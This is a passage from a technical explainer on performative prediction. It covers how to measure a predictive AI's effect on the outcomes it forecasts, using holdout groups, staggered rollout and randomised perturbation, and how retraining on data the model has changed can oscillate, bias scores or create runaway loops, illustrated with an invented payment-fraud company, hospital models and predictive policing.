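N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where χ² is 3.841 at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 12 and 8 per 10,000, N is about 48,000. At that size the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the company would miss the effect about half the time. A four-in-five chance of detecting it takes about 98,000 payments per group. Because the difference between the rates enters as a square, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many cases.

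With 100,000 payments in each group, the company would find about 120 wrongful payments in the holdout and 80 under the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the deployment effect runs from −6.8 to −1.2 per 10,000. If the company also has records of 100,000 payments from the year before, the interval for outside drift runs from −0.9 to +4.9 per 10,000. The company can be fairly sure that the AI helped, but not that outside conditions got worse.

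The formula comes from a test that can detect feedback before anyone has trained a model. In each case, people receive one of two predictions, chosen by coin flip. If outcomes differ between the two groups, the predictions must be influencing the outcomes. In the paper's simulations, the test could not detect an effect even with 10,000 cases per prediction when the two outcome rates were nearly equal. Because it compares averages, it can also miss predictions that raise harm in some cases and lower it in others. Few finance departments would agree to send reviewers random fraud warnings, so the test probably suits low-stakes predictions better.

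### The best size for a holdout group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want holdout groups mainly as a source of training data that the model has not influenced. A larger group makes the next version of the model more accurate but leaves more cases without the model's help. Let N now be the total number of cases and n the number held out. Each held-out case has an average cost k₁, and each remaining case has an average cost k₂(n), which falls as the model gets more training data. The total cost is

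ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

At the best size, the slope of ℓ is zero, which gives

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n)(N − n).

The left side is the loss from holding out one more case, and the right side is the loss that the data from that case prevents across all the others. If each extra case improves the model less than the one before, the left side rises and the right side shrinks as n grows, so the two sides are equal at a single best holdout size.

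If the average cost per case is k₁ without the model and k₂(n) = c + a/n with a model trained on n held-out cases, the best holdout size for N cases in total is n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Suppose the invented company makes a million payments. Without the model, 12 per 10,000 are wrongful, and with it, 8 + 40,000/n per 10,000 are. The best holdout is then 100,000 payments, and the company can expect 876 wrongful payments, against 1,200 with no model. Halving or doubling the holdout raises the total only to 896. If the company made four million payments, the best holdout would double to 200,000, which is 5% of payments instead of 10%.

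The paper's medical example concerns pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Doctors can use a risk score called ASPRE to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, so N is about 400,000. They assume that doctors treat the 10% of women with the highest scores. The best holdout is 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia expected over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gives a holdout of 13,313 women, about 3,000 more, but only eight fewer expected cases (8,164). The researchers advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise much faster when the holdout is too small.

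They had no access to the original patient data and estimated the score's improvement from synthetic data. They also give the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score as 2.2% in one place and 2.35% in another. The 10,271 women would have roughly 17 more cases at the first rate, or 32 more at the second, than if doctors had used the score for them too.

A holdout group of the best size for training may still be too small to measure the deployment's effect. With the same figures, an 80% chance of detecting the score's benefit would require holding out between about 18,000 and 65,000 women. To serve both purposes, the group needs to be the larger of the two sizes.

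### The objection to leaving people out

The ethical objection to holdouts is that some women, those 17 or 32 cases, would become ill because chance denied them a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse overall. A score that nobody updates goes out of date, and one retrained on outcomes it has already changed becomes biased (see the next section). Either way, everyone receives inaccurate predictions, whereas a holdout deprives only a small group of useful ones. Under their assumptions, the total excess loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a holdout, but grows at least in proportion to N with either alternative.

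They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and that it is easier to make for tooth decay than for a deadly disease. The argument also considers only total outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether holding people out is fair to them. A woman left out this year may never benefit from the score's next version. This fairness objection is weakest at launch, when nobody yet knows whether the AI does more good than harm. It is also weak when a company risks only its own money, though a supplier could be harmed too if its payment goes to a thief.

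### Staggered rollout and random changes to the model

Fybish and Susnjak think holdouts would be difficult for both their hospital readmission model and their mortality model. One alternative is a staggered rollout, in which everyone eventually gets the AI, but in random order. Suppose the invented company randomly divides its branches into groups A and B, and both have 10 wrongful payments per 10,000 in the first quarter. In the second quarter, only group A uses the agent. Its rate falls to 7 while group B's rises to 11, so outside drift is +1 and the deployment effect is −4.

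In the third quarter both groups use the agent and both have a rate of 8. Outside drift may have grown to +2 while the agent remained as effective as before, or drift may have stayed at +1 while the effect shrank to −3 because reviewers became careless. The company can't tell which, because nobody is still working without the agent. A slower rollout postpones this problem and gives slow effects time to appear while a comparison is still possible.

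A company can also vary the model's predictions at random while still using the model to protect every case. It might add 1 per 10,000 to the predicted harm rate shown to managers in a random half of the branches. If the real harm rate in those branches is 0.25 per 10,000 lower than in the others, the feedback strength b is −0.25. This design measures the response to a small change in the prediction. To estimate the effect of the whole deployment, the company would have to assume that b stays the same for larger changes, including removing the model.

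Small changes have small effects, which take a lot of data to detect. At a harm rate of about 8 per 10,000 payments, detecting a difference of 0.25 per 10,000 would take around 20 million payments in each group. A company with less data can make larger changes or measure something more common than harm, such as how often reviewers telephone a supplier.

When even a small experiment is impossible, Boeken and colleagues suggest recording what people would do if they saw the AI's prediction. Before deployment, one doctor sees the prediction and writes down the treatment they would choose, while another doctor, who has not seen it, chooses the treatment the patient receives. Combined with data on how each treatment turns out, these recorded choices give an estimate of the deployment effect before the system influences any patient. In their simulation, the method estimated that deployment would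 reduce bad outcomes by 47 percentage points, which matched what happened after deployment. Real doctors may decide differently when their decision determines the patient's treatment, and the estimate is again valid only if the AI affects outcomes solely through the recorded action.

### Performative power

A different measure applies to the range of changes that an organisation could make. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

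P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of participants and F is the set of changes the firm could make. Participant u's data is z(u) under the present algorithm and z_f(u) under change f. The sum runs over all participants. "Sup" means the largest value over all changes in F, so the measured effect of any single change gives a lower bound on P.

Distances are never negative, so harm prevented in one case can't cancel harm caused in another. If the hypothetical agent prevents 5 wrongful payments per 10,000 and causes 3 new ones, the average effect is −2 per 10,000, but the agent has changed the outcomes of 8 payments. Comparison with a holdout group can measure only the average effect, because nobody can observe the same payment both with and without the agent.

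Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering. The performative risk of an ordinary model, trained on past data, exceeds that of the optimal model by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. If a firm has good evidence that P is small, standard training is enough. But P covers every change in the set F, so finding a small effect from one change doesn't rule out a large effect from another.

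Some existing data give lower bounds on a deployment's effect. *Performative Power* uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's average.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power with an experiment. Eighty-five people installed a browser extension that chose an arrangement of results at random for each search, for example by swapping the first two. The extension hid the page until the new order was ready, usually for about 40 milliseconds, and kept the same arrangement if someone reloaded the page or repeated the search. The researchers discarded the data from each person's first four days in case knowing about the study had affected their behaviour.

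In about 57,000 searches, nearly all on Google, the top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Google's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.19. Moving the result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Microsoft's *The Importance of Search Result Location* (2013) also reports a loss of half, from a test on the company's own search engine. The extension's users were people the researchers knew and trusted, so it is reassuring that a much larger operator's test agrees.

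Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Click data from any one order would therefore have seemed to confirm that the order was right, so the researchers had to change the order randomly to measure how much of the preference came from position.

### Detecting feedback in a stream of cases

Many companies run drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data change. Ordinary detectors give no information about the cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose one that does, by temporarily replacing the model's predictions with an artificial pattern.

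At the invented company, the method might label all invoices under $2,000 as risky and all larger ones as safe, regardless of their other features. It swaps the labels every 1,000 invoices. Within each period, it compares the first 100 invoices with the last 100 to check whether either size has become more common. If forgers keep moving to whichever size is currently labeled safe, the mix of invoices will shift in step with the swaps, which drift from outside causes would not be expected to do.

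In simulations of 100,000 cases, detection improved with longer periods, which gave the feedback more time to build up. It weakened when the researchers sent fewer cases through the pattern and left more to an ordinary model. When there was no feedback, the method still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, and the upper end of that range is well above the 1% implied by its significance level. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested the method on real datasets to which they had added artificial feedback.

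The paper mentions fraud detection as a natural setting for self-negating feedback. Arbitrary labels are expensive there, because forged invoices would go through whenever their size counted as safe. The method also detects changes in which cases arrive, but if the same invoices keep arriving and only their outcomes change, the company still needs a holdout group.

### Confidence intervals when a model shapes its own data

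An ordinary confidence interval works for comparing random groups within one period, as long as the cases don't influence one another. It can be too narrow for a model that the company has retrained several times, because errors in one version alter the data the next version learns from.

Take the simplest case, a harm model that consists of one predicted rate. Each year the company resets the prediction to the harm rate it has just observed. If the real rate responds to the prediction with feedback strength b, an error of e in this year's prediction adds be to next year's, on top of new sampling error. Write V for the variance of the sampling error in a single year. If b lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total error settles at

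V/(1 − b²).

The standard error is 3% larger than the usual formula gives when b = −0.25, and 67% larger when b = 0.8. In the second case, a 95% interval calculated with the usual formula would contain the correct value only about 76% of the time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived intervals that allow for these inherited errors in models with many parameters. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity: From Policy Feedback to Self-Evolving Systems*, extended the method to models updated in small steps and to AI systems that help produce their own training data. They make small deliberate changes to the deployed policy to measure how strongly the data respond. Their intervals hold after a fixed number of deployments if each provides enough data, whereas earlier work needed the number of updates to grow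 without limit. This is useful where every deployment is expensive.

They tested the method on synthetic data, on a partly simulated education programme, and on a language-model router whose choices determine which responses it later learns from. Ordinary intervals from a single round of training were about right for that round's target but often failed to contain the stable model. In a synthetic test with stronger feedback, repeated retraining did not fix this, because the intervals still did not account for the inherited errors.

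Gao and colleagues work with the distribution map, which doesn't include drift from causes outside the deployment. A company that faces both this drift and changes caused by its deployment therefore still needs a comparison group.

### When one group affects the other

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that treating one case doesn't affect the others. Boeken and colleagues build this assumption into their causal model, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues need it for their searches, which is one reason they made changes too small for most people to notice. Fraudsters are likely to violate it because they look for payments that nobody checks.

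The figures of 10, 12 and 8 from the start of this section could also come from forgers moving their invoices to avoid review. Suppose the holdout contains half of all payments and there is no outside drift. Forgers notice the reviews and move some of their invoices to the unreviewed half, which raises the holdout rate from 10 to 12 and lowers the reviewed rate from 10 to 8. The average is still 10. Comparing the two halves gives a deployment effect of −4, even though the agent hasn't prevented any forgeries.

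A smaller holdout reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If a tenth of payments are held out and the two rates are again 12 and 8 per 10,000, the overall rate is 8.4. With no outside drift, the agent has cut wrongful payments by 1.6 per 10,000 overall, less than half the difference of 4 between the two rates.

Spillover can also make the benefit look too small. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that people who use a score may learn how it behaves and apply that to cases without one. For example, a reviewer who learns from the model that changed bank details are a bad sign will start noticing them in held-out payments too. The researchers suggest randomising whole groups, so that each member of staff handles only held-out cases or only cases with scores. This prevents spillover through staff, but not through forgers who can reach both groups.

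The company can test for spillover by varying how much of its business the agent covers. It might use the agent for 10% of payments in some randomly chosen branches and 90% in others. If the payments the agent doesn't handle go wrong more often in the 90% branches, forgers are probably switching to those payments.

### Whole regions and universal use

Comparing entire regions keeps more of the spillover inside each group. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a German employment service that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. The service could try a new model only in Bavaria, or in randomly chosen job centres, before using it everywhere. Randomly chosen job centres give the better comparison, because Bavaria's labour market may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

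Randomising whole branches requires more payments than randomising payments individually. Payments in the same branch share staff, suppliers and local criminals, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. If each branch handles m payments and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many payments. With 10,000 payments per branch and a correlation of only 0.001, it needs eleven times as many. This raises the 98,000 payments per group calculated earlier to more than a million, or about 108 branches per group. Comparing just two regions is closer to comparing two observations, however many payments the regions handle.

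Even a well-run regional test may not predict what happens after a full rollout. Rodemann and colleagues study the worst case, in which the people in the test behave as the model predicts and the wider population then does the opposite. At the invented company, forgers might ignore a pilot in a few branches and change their methods only once every branch uses the agent. They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their analysis of German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the guarantee on the model's accuracy beyond its sample weakened as the service assigned more people to training.

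Once everyone uses the AI, part of its effect can no longer be measured. Forgers who give up on the invented company may move on to other companies, and an experiment inside one company counts their departure as a benefit. If every company deploys a similar agent, the forgers have no easier target. They may find new methods or stop forging, and adding up the benefits each company measured on its own won't show which.

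A small permanent holdout group would still measure the agent's effect on one payment while the agent checks nearly all the others. That can differ greatly from the effect of the whole deployment. If years of reviews have driven most forgers away, held-out payments will be almost as safe as the rest, and the company may wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the agent.

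## Retraining on data the deployment has changed

When a model's predictions go wrong, most owners retrain it on recent cases, deploy the new model, and repeat the process some months later. This works well if outside drift caused the errors, since the recent cases reflect the new conditions. But if the deployment caused them, the recent cases reflect conditions that the old model's predictions helped produce, and the new model will change those conditions again.

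Suppose managers at the invented payment company look at the predicted rate of wrongful payments to decide how many reviewers to employ. With no reviewers, 12 of every 10,000 payments would be wrongful. Each unit of predicted harm leads to enough reviewing to prevent half a unit of real harm, so that, per 10,000 payments,

harm = 12 − 0.5 × prediction.

The feedback strength b is −0.5. The company first predicts a rate of 10 from the staff's old records, but the real rate is 7. It retrains and predicts 7, managers cut the number of reviewers, and the rate rises to 8.5. If the company measures each rate exactly, the predictions run 10, 7, 8.5, 7.75, 8.125 and settle at 8. A prediction of 8 leads to a rate of 8, so retraining returns the same model.

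If the managers react more strongly, so that b is −1.2, the predictions no longer settle with retraining. Starting from 6, they run 4.8, 6.24, 4.51, 6.59, and the swings keep growing. A stable prediction still exists, at 12/2.2 = 5.45, but each retraining overshoots it by 1.2 times the previous error. After twelve retrainings the prediction passes 10, where the formula would make harm negative. Real harm can't fall below zero, so after that the predictions alternate between 0 and 12, because the company employs no reviewers when it predicts no harm, and harm then reaches the full 12.

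### When repeated retraining settles

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues published a general condition under which retraining settles. They define repeated retraining as

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E over z ~ D(θₜ) of ℓ(z; θ),

so each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced. From any starting point, the procedure converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, γ is the curvature of the loss, and β is its smoothness (β is unrelated to the feedback strength b). The loss rises by at least (γ/2)d² when the parameters move a distance d from the best fit. Its slope changes by at most β times the size of any change in the parameters or the data.

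Suppose the parameters of two models differ by a distance d. Deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this change can move its lowest point by at most εβd/γ. After retraining, the two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When this factor is below 1, as the condition requires, each retraining brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point.

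For a single predicted rate with squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the size of b. The condition then requires b to lie between −1 and 1, so −0.5 meets it but −1.2 does not. Convergence can still be slow even when the condition is met. Each retraining halves the error when b = −0.5, but when b = −0.9 it takes 22 retrainings to remove 90% of the error, which is nearly two years if the company retrains every month. In theory the predictions never exactly reach their stable value, so in practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people stop once the updates fall below a set threshold. That test can mislead if the company retrains before people have had time to react to the latest version.

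Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also give examples in which retraining fails when one of their assumptions does not hold. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail however weak the feedback is. A straight-line loss is lowest at one end of the parameter's permitted range, and a slight shift in the data can move the lowest point to the other end. In their example, the parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

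When retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be close to the best available. If the loss changes with the data at a rate of at most L, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. When feedback is weak, looking for the optimal model would therefore improve accuracy little.

### Thresholds and pooled data

The condition also fails when a small change in the prediction triggers a large change in behaviour. In an earlier example, the invented company hired reviewers only if the forecast reached 8, and the real rate was 5 if it hired them and 10 if it did not. Retraining on the latest data then makes the forecast alternate between 10 and 5 indefinitely.

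Farina and Perdomo (2026) say in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. The real chance of graduating jumps at that point. With a jump, there may be no single stable model. Even without a jump, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard if the feedback is too strong for the 2020 condition. PPAD-hard problems are a class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

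Farina and Perdomo propose keeping every version the training produces and picking one at random for each deployment. They measure the training method by its regret, which is the total loss of the deployed versions minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. After T rounds, no single model can beat the random mixture on the data the mixture itself produces by more than the regret divided by T. This holds however people respond to the predictions. For squared error, retraining on all the data since launch, instead of only the latest batch, is a simple method with low regret.

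In the hiring example, pooling equal batches of data gives predictions of 10, 5, 7.5, 8.33, 7.5 and 8, and later ones stay close to 8. Like Perdomo's randomised forecasts, these are right only on average. Pooling works better when the response is smooth. With b = −1.2 and a starting prediction of 6, the next predictions are 4.8, 5.52, 5.47 and 5.46, approaching the stable value of 5.45, whereas retraining on only the latest batch produces swings that keep growing.

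Pooling takes few resources and doesn't require knowing b. But old cases keep influencing the model after outside conditions have changed, so a company facing rapid drift can't rely on pooling for long.

### Stable signals

A different way to calm the swings is to hold the predictions down. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, divides the average outcome for a case x into a part that the model cannot affect and a part that it can:

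E[Y | x] = s(x) + b·h(x),

where h is the deployed model. He calls the first part the stable signal. For online videos it might be the quality of a video, which affects how long people watch whatever the platform predicts. At the invented company it is the rate of 12 that would occur without reviewers.

The training loss in his analysis is squared error plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction. Developers usually add such a penalty, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it weakens the feedback. Each new prediction is

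fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ),

and the predictions converge to s/(1 + δ − b) if b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore stabilise feedback of any strength.

But the penalty makes the predictions wrong. With b = −1.2 and δ = 0.5, the company's predictions run 6, 3.2, 5.44, 3.65, 5.08 and settle at 4.44, while the real rate is 12 − 1.2 × 4.44 = 6.67. The model understates harm by a third, and managers who trust it employ too few reviewers. At the stable prediction of 5.45, the real rate would also be 5.45, so the penalty causes about 121 extra wrongful payments in every million.

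Hardt's remedy is to work out b and correct for the penalty. Two retrainings are enough if the company measures each rate exactly. In the first example the predictions began 10, 7, 8.5, so

b = (8.5 − 7)/(7 − 10) = −0.5.

The stable signal is then 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, and the stable prediction is 12/1.5 = 8. The company can adopt 8 at once instead of waiting for the predictions to settle. The method also works when each retraining moves the prediction further from the stable one. For example, the sequence 6, 4.8, 6.24 gives b = −1.2 and a stable prediction of 5.45. If the company used a penalty, it multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ to get b.

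Real measurements contain sampling error, and dividing one small difference by another magnifies that error. With 100,000 payments between retrainings, the standard error of b in the first example is about 0.4. An estimate of −0.5 would be compatible with no feedback and nearly compatible with −1.2, so the company couldn't tell whether retraining would settle. With a million payments, the standard error falls to about 0.13.

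Hardt concludes that retraining with a penalty preserves the ranking of cases by their stable signal, but not the absolute rates. If 90% of clicks on a platform depended on the display order and 10% on quality, retraining would end up ranking items by quality. This result is less reassuring for a harm model, because the company needs the absolute rates to set budgets and staffing.

Even the ranking can be wrong if b varies between cases. Hardt also covers this kind of feedback, for which the stable prediction without a penalty is s(x)/(1 − b(x)). Suppose foreign payments have a stable signal of 20 per 10,000 and b = −0.8, while domestic payments have a stable signal of 15 and no feedback. Retraining settles at 11.1 for foreign payments and 15 for domestic ones. Both predictions are correct while the reviews continue, but a manager who used them to decide where to stop reviewing would choose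 foreign payments, the more dangerous group.

### When the outside world moves as well

Hardt's calculation of b assumes that the stable signal stays the same. If it changes from one round to the next, the difference between successive predictions becomes

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = b(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ),

and a single sequence of predictions can't separate the two terms on the right. Say forgers become bolder after the company's first retraining, and the signal rises from 12 to 13.5. The third prediction is then 10 instead of 8.5, and the ratio gives b = (10 − 7)/(7 − 10) = −1. The company would conclude that retraining will never settle. If the signal fell to 10.5 instead, the third prediction would be 7, and the company would conclude that its predictions had no effect. The true b is −0.5 in both cases.

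A holdout group solves this if the company can use it to measure how far the signal moved, then subtract that movement before dividing. The company can also avoid the problem by randomly varying the predictions between branches, as described earlier.

Retraining may still work reasonably well while the outside world moves. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data at time t as a mixture:

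Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

A share 1 − αₜ of the data responds to the deployed model as before. The remaining share αₜ comes from a distribution Pₜ that the model cannot affect but that may change over time. Each moment therefore has its own stable model, which retraining has to track.

The unresponsive share weakens the feedback, so retraining can tolerate a stronger reaction from the rest. The condition relaxes to

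ε < γ/((1 − α_min)β),

where α_min is the smallest unresponsive share in any round. If 40% of the invented company's payments don't respond to predictions and the other 60% respond with b = −1.2, the overall feedback strength is only −0.72. Retraining, which swung out of control when all payments responded, now settles as long as outside conditions hold still.

They don't hold still, so Lee and Zrnic measure how much accuracy the company loses by always being a step behind. Write θₜ^PS for the stable model at time t and Δₜ for the distance from it to the next stable model. Their regret is the total performative risk of the deployed models minus that of the moving stable models, and it satisfies

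regret ≤ L/(1 − κ) × (‖θ₁ − θ₁^PS‖ + Σ Δₜ), with κ = (1 − α_min)εβ/γ.

L limits how fast the performative risk changes with the parameters. The first term in the large bracket is the distance between the first model and its stable counterpart, and the sum is the total distance the stable model moves afterwards. If outside conditions change once and then stay fixed, the sum stops growing and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If they keep changing at the same pace, the bound grows with every round and no longer guarantees that the company will catch up.

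Lee and Zrnic simulated retraining using credit data on 30,000 people. They fitted a distribution to the data and assumed that some applicants changed their features to get a better score, while others did not react. When the features of the group that did not react changed at random in each round, retraining did better if that group shrank quickly. It did better with a large group if those features stayed fixed. Data from people who don't react therefore steady retraining when they are stable, but retraining can't keep up when they change erratically.

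The model assumes that the responsive share always responds in the same way. Reviewers who grow careless over several months break this assumption.

### How retraining can undo a model's success

The results so far concern whether predictions settle and how accurate they are. But a retrained model can be accurate and still lead people to withdraw the protection that made its predictions of low risk true, as in Boeken and colleagues' simulated alarm. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term "naive updating" for the practice of fitting a new risk score to cases where people acted because of the old score, and then replacing the old score with the new one.

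They give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital. The first score shows the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug. The records used for the next score pair each patient's original prescription with the outcome after the doctor stopped it. The drug now appears much safer than it is, so doctors who rely on the second score may leave patients on it.

Liley and colleagues model this as a chain of rounds. In each round, people observe a case, calculate its risk, intervene more strongly if the risk is higher, and then see the outcome. The new score ρₜ is therefore a decreasing function h of the old one:

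ρₜ₊₁ = h(ρₜ).

Because h is decreasing, it has exactly one stable value here. If its slope at that value is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they started at the stable one, as the invented company's predictions did between 0 and 12. If interventions respond weakly enough to the scores, the scores settle. But even then, using them to allocate a limited intervention budget generally doesn't prevent as much harm as possible.

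Better statistical methods don't remove the problem. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new fitting method would be more accurate than the last if nobody intervened, yet the deployed score becomes less accurate. An owner who compared the old and new scores in use might reject the better method.

They accept naive updating when nobody uses the score to choose an action, as with an estimate of surgical risk that doctors only pass on to patients. They also accept it when the score's owner cares only about accuracy and has reason to expect convergence. Otherwise they suggest modelling the interventions explicitly, keeping a holdout group, or fixing the intervention rule in advance so that its effect is known.

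They also describe keeping the old score in use and adding the new one after it. At the invented company, the first model would keep sending payments to reviewers, and a second model would learn which wrongful payments still got through. This avoids mistaking prevented harm for low risk, because the protection that keeps the rates low stays in place. However, the added interventions can become arbitrarily expensive, and in some simulated settings the scores behaved chaotically instead of settling.

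Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the possible damage in hospitals by simulating the use of predictive models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The admissions came from two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within the first five days, and the researchers compared three ways of using them:

| Scenario | Simulated loss |
|---|---|
| Hospitals use a model that predicts death, then retrain it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
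| Hospitals use a kidney-injury model, then build a new model that predicts death | 8% to 15% of the new model's specificity |
| Hospitals use both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The figures come from I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a model leaves unflagged, which in the first two scenarios is the share of survivors it leaves unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the researchers measured the loss in the first scenario with the model set to catch 90% of deaths. If a model starts with a specificity of 90%, a 9% relative loss raises the share of survivors it flags from 10% to about 18%, and a 39% relative loss would raise it to about 45%.

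Vaid and colleagues explain that successful treatment weakens the link between how ill patients are on arrival and how likely they are to die. The model is then retrained on data that include severely ill patients who survived, but the data don't show that an alarm saved them. To catch the same share of deaths, the retrained model has to flag many more patients who would have lived.

In the second scenario, an owner can't solve the problem by looking only at one model's history. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the kidney model changes the data for a model that predicts something else. In the third scenario, acting on one model's prediction makes the other model's information out of date. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that each prediction would then need freshly collected data, which can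 be expensive or impractical.

These losses are simulated, so they don't show that real hospitals have suffered losses of this size. Their size depends on how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. The direction of the effect is easier to accept, because it follows from the way the records mix untreated risk with the results of treatment. The researchers recommend simulating any update plan at each site before using it there, and recording which patients' care the predictions influenced. Most of the remedies they discuss require that record.

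### Records that follow the search for harm

In the hospital simulation, predictions reduced real harm and the records showed the reduction. Predictions can also change how much harm people find, even when the amount of harm stays the same. Retraining then strengthens the original prediction instead of weakening it.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, sends a police officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The share of each colour represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

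If both areas have the same crime rate, the shares settle at a random value that depends on the initial number of balls and on early luck, and that value need not be close to one half. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the second. The first area then produces no new records that could correct the mistake.

Using data from Oakland, the researchers simulated dividing police between two areas, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 days for each pair. They paired the area with the most recorded incidents first with the runner-up, then with a randomly chosen area. Dividing police in proportion to estimated drug crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the top area in the first pair and 61.0% in the second. The urn sent 100% there in both. When the researchers ran PredPol, a real policing program, on simulated crimes, its allocations varied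 widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the police are. If such reports count as much as crimes the police discover, the formula in the paper gives shares of about 60% and 66%, still above the correct 56.7% and 61.0%. The calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic.

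Their correction changes only the training records. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. Alternatively, the system can keep every record and weight each one by one divided by the chance that police were in that area. In the simulations, the corrected systems moved close to the true shares, though PredPol's results remained noisy.

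The invented company could use the same weights. Suppose foreign and domestic payments both have 10 wrongful payments per 10,000, and reviewers check a random 90% of the foreign ones but only 10% of the domestic ones. If nobody notices the wrongful payments that escape review, the company will record 9 per 10,000 for foreign payments and 1 for domestic ones. Dividing these rates by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 10 for both. The company can't make this correction for a group that reviewers never check, so it has to keep checking a few payments at random in every group. It also needs to know the real chance of review, which it may not know if reviewers pick cases by instinct.

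### Whether to retrain

With b = −0.5 again, the invented company can choose among three predictions, all per 10,000 payments:

| Choice | Prediction | Best use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on payments made under the AI | 8 | Forecasting actual losses | The company withdraws reviews because harm is low |
| Retrain on the holdout group only | 12 | Deciding which payments need review | The group contains too few wrongful payments to learn from |
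| Leave the model alone | 10 | Keeping predictions steady while the company measures the deployment effect | Outside drift makes the model steadily worse |

Retraining on all the data is reasonable when the company wants to know what will happen with the AI in use. The company should first check that b lies well inside the range from −1 to 1, preferably using random variation between branches. If outside conditions are fairly steady, pooling the data since launch reduces the risk of swings.

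Retraining on the holdout group alone can't produce the swings described above because, apart from any spillover, the model's predictions don't affect the payments it learns from. If managers employ reviewers based on its prediction of 12, the real rate falls to 6. The gap between 12 and 6 is the harm the reviews prevent, so the company should not correct it as an error.

The drawback is the small amount of data. If the company holds out 100,000 payments a year, only about 120 of them will be wrongful, too few to train a complicated model. The company could keep the old model's ranking and use the holdout group only to correct the overall level of its risk estimates, at least until it has several years of data. The older cases would be out of date by then if fraud had changed.

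Leaving the model alone keeps the company from feeding its own influence back into the predictions. It also makes changes in outcomes easier to interpret, since a new swing can't come from a change to the model, although people may still be adapting to it. But the company can't leave the model alone indefinitely. During the first wave of COVID-19, changes in patients and care altered the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to I.M. Matters.

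An owner who has no holdout group and no record of which cases people acted on should usually keep the current model for a short time while setting up both. The owner may have to retrain sooner if changes unrelated to the deployment have already made the predictions dangerous. In that case, the owner should keep the existing reviews running until a random sample of unreviewed cases shows which reviews are safe to drop.

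## Projecting harm rates with insurers' methods

A harm model retrained on last year's payments reflects last year's conditions, but its owner usually needs an estimate for a later period, when outside conditions will have changed and a newer version of the AI may be in use. Insurers have the same problem because they set prices before the losses they cover occur. Actuaries estimate those losses by starting from past data and adjusting for each way the forecast period will differ.

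### Frequency, severity and pure premium

In a 2016 textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, Werner and Modlin define three measures:

- frequency = number of claims ÷ exposure
- severity = total losses ÷ number of claims
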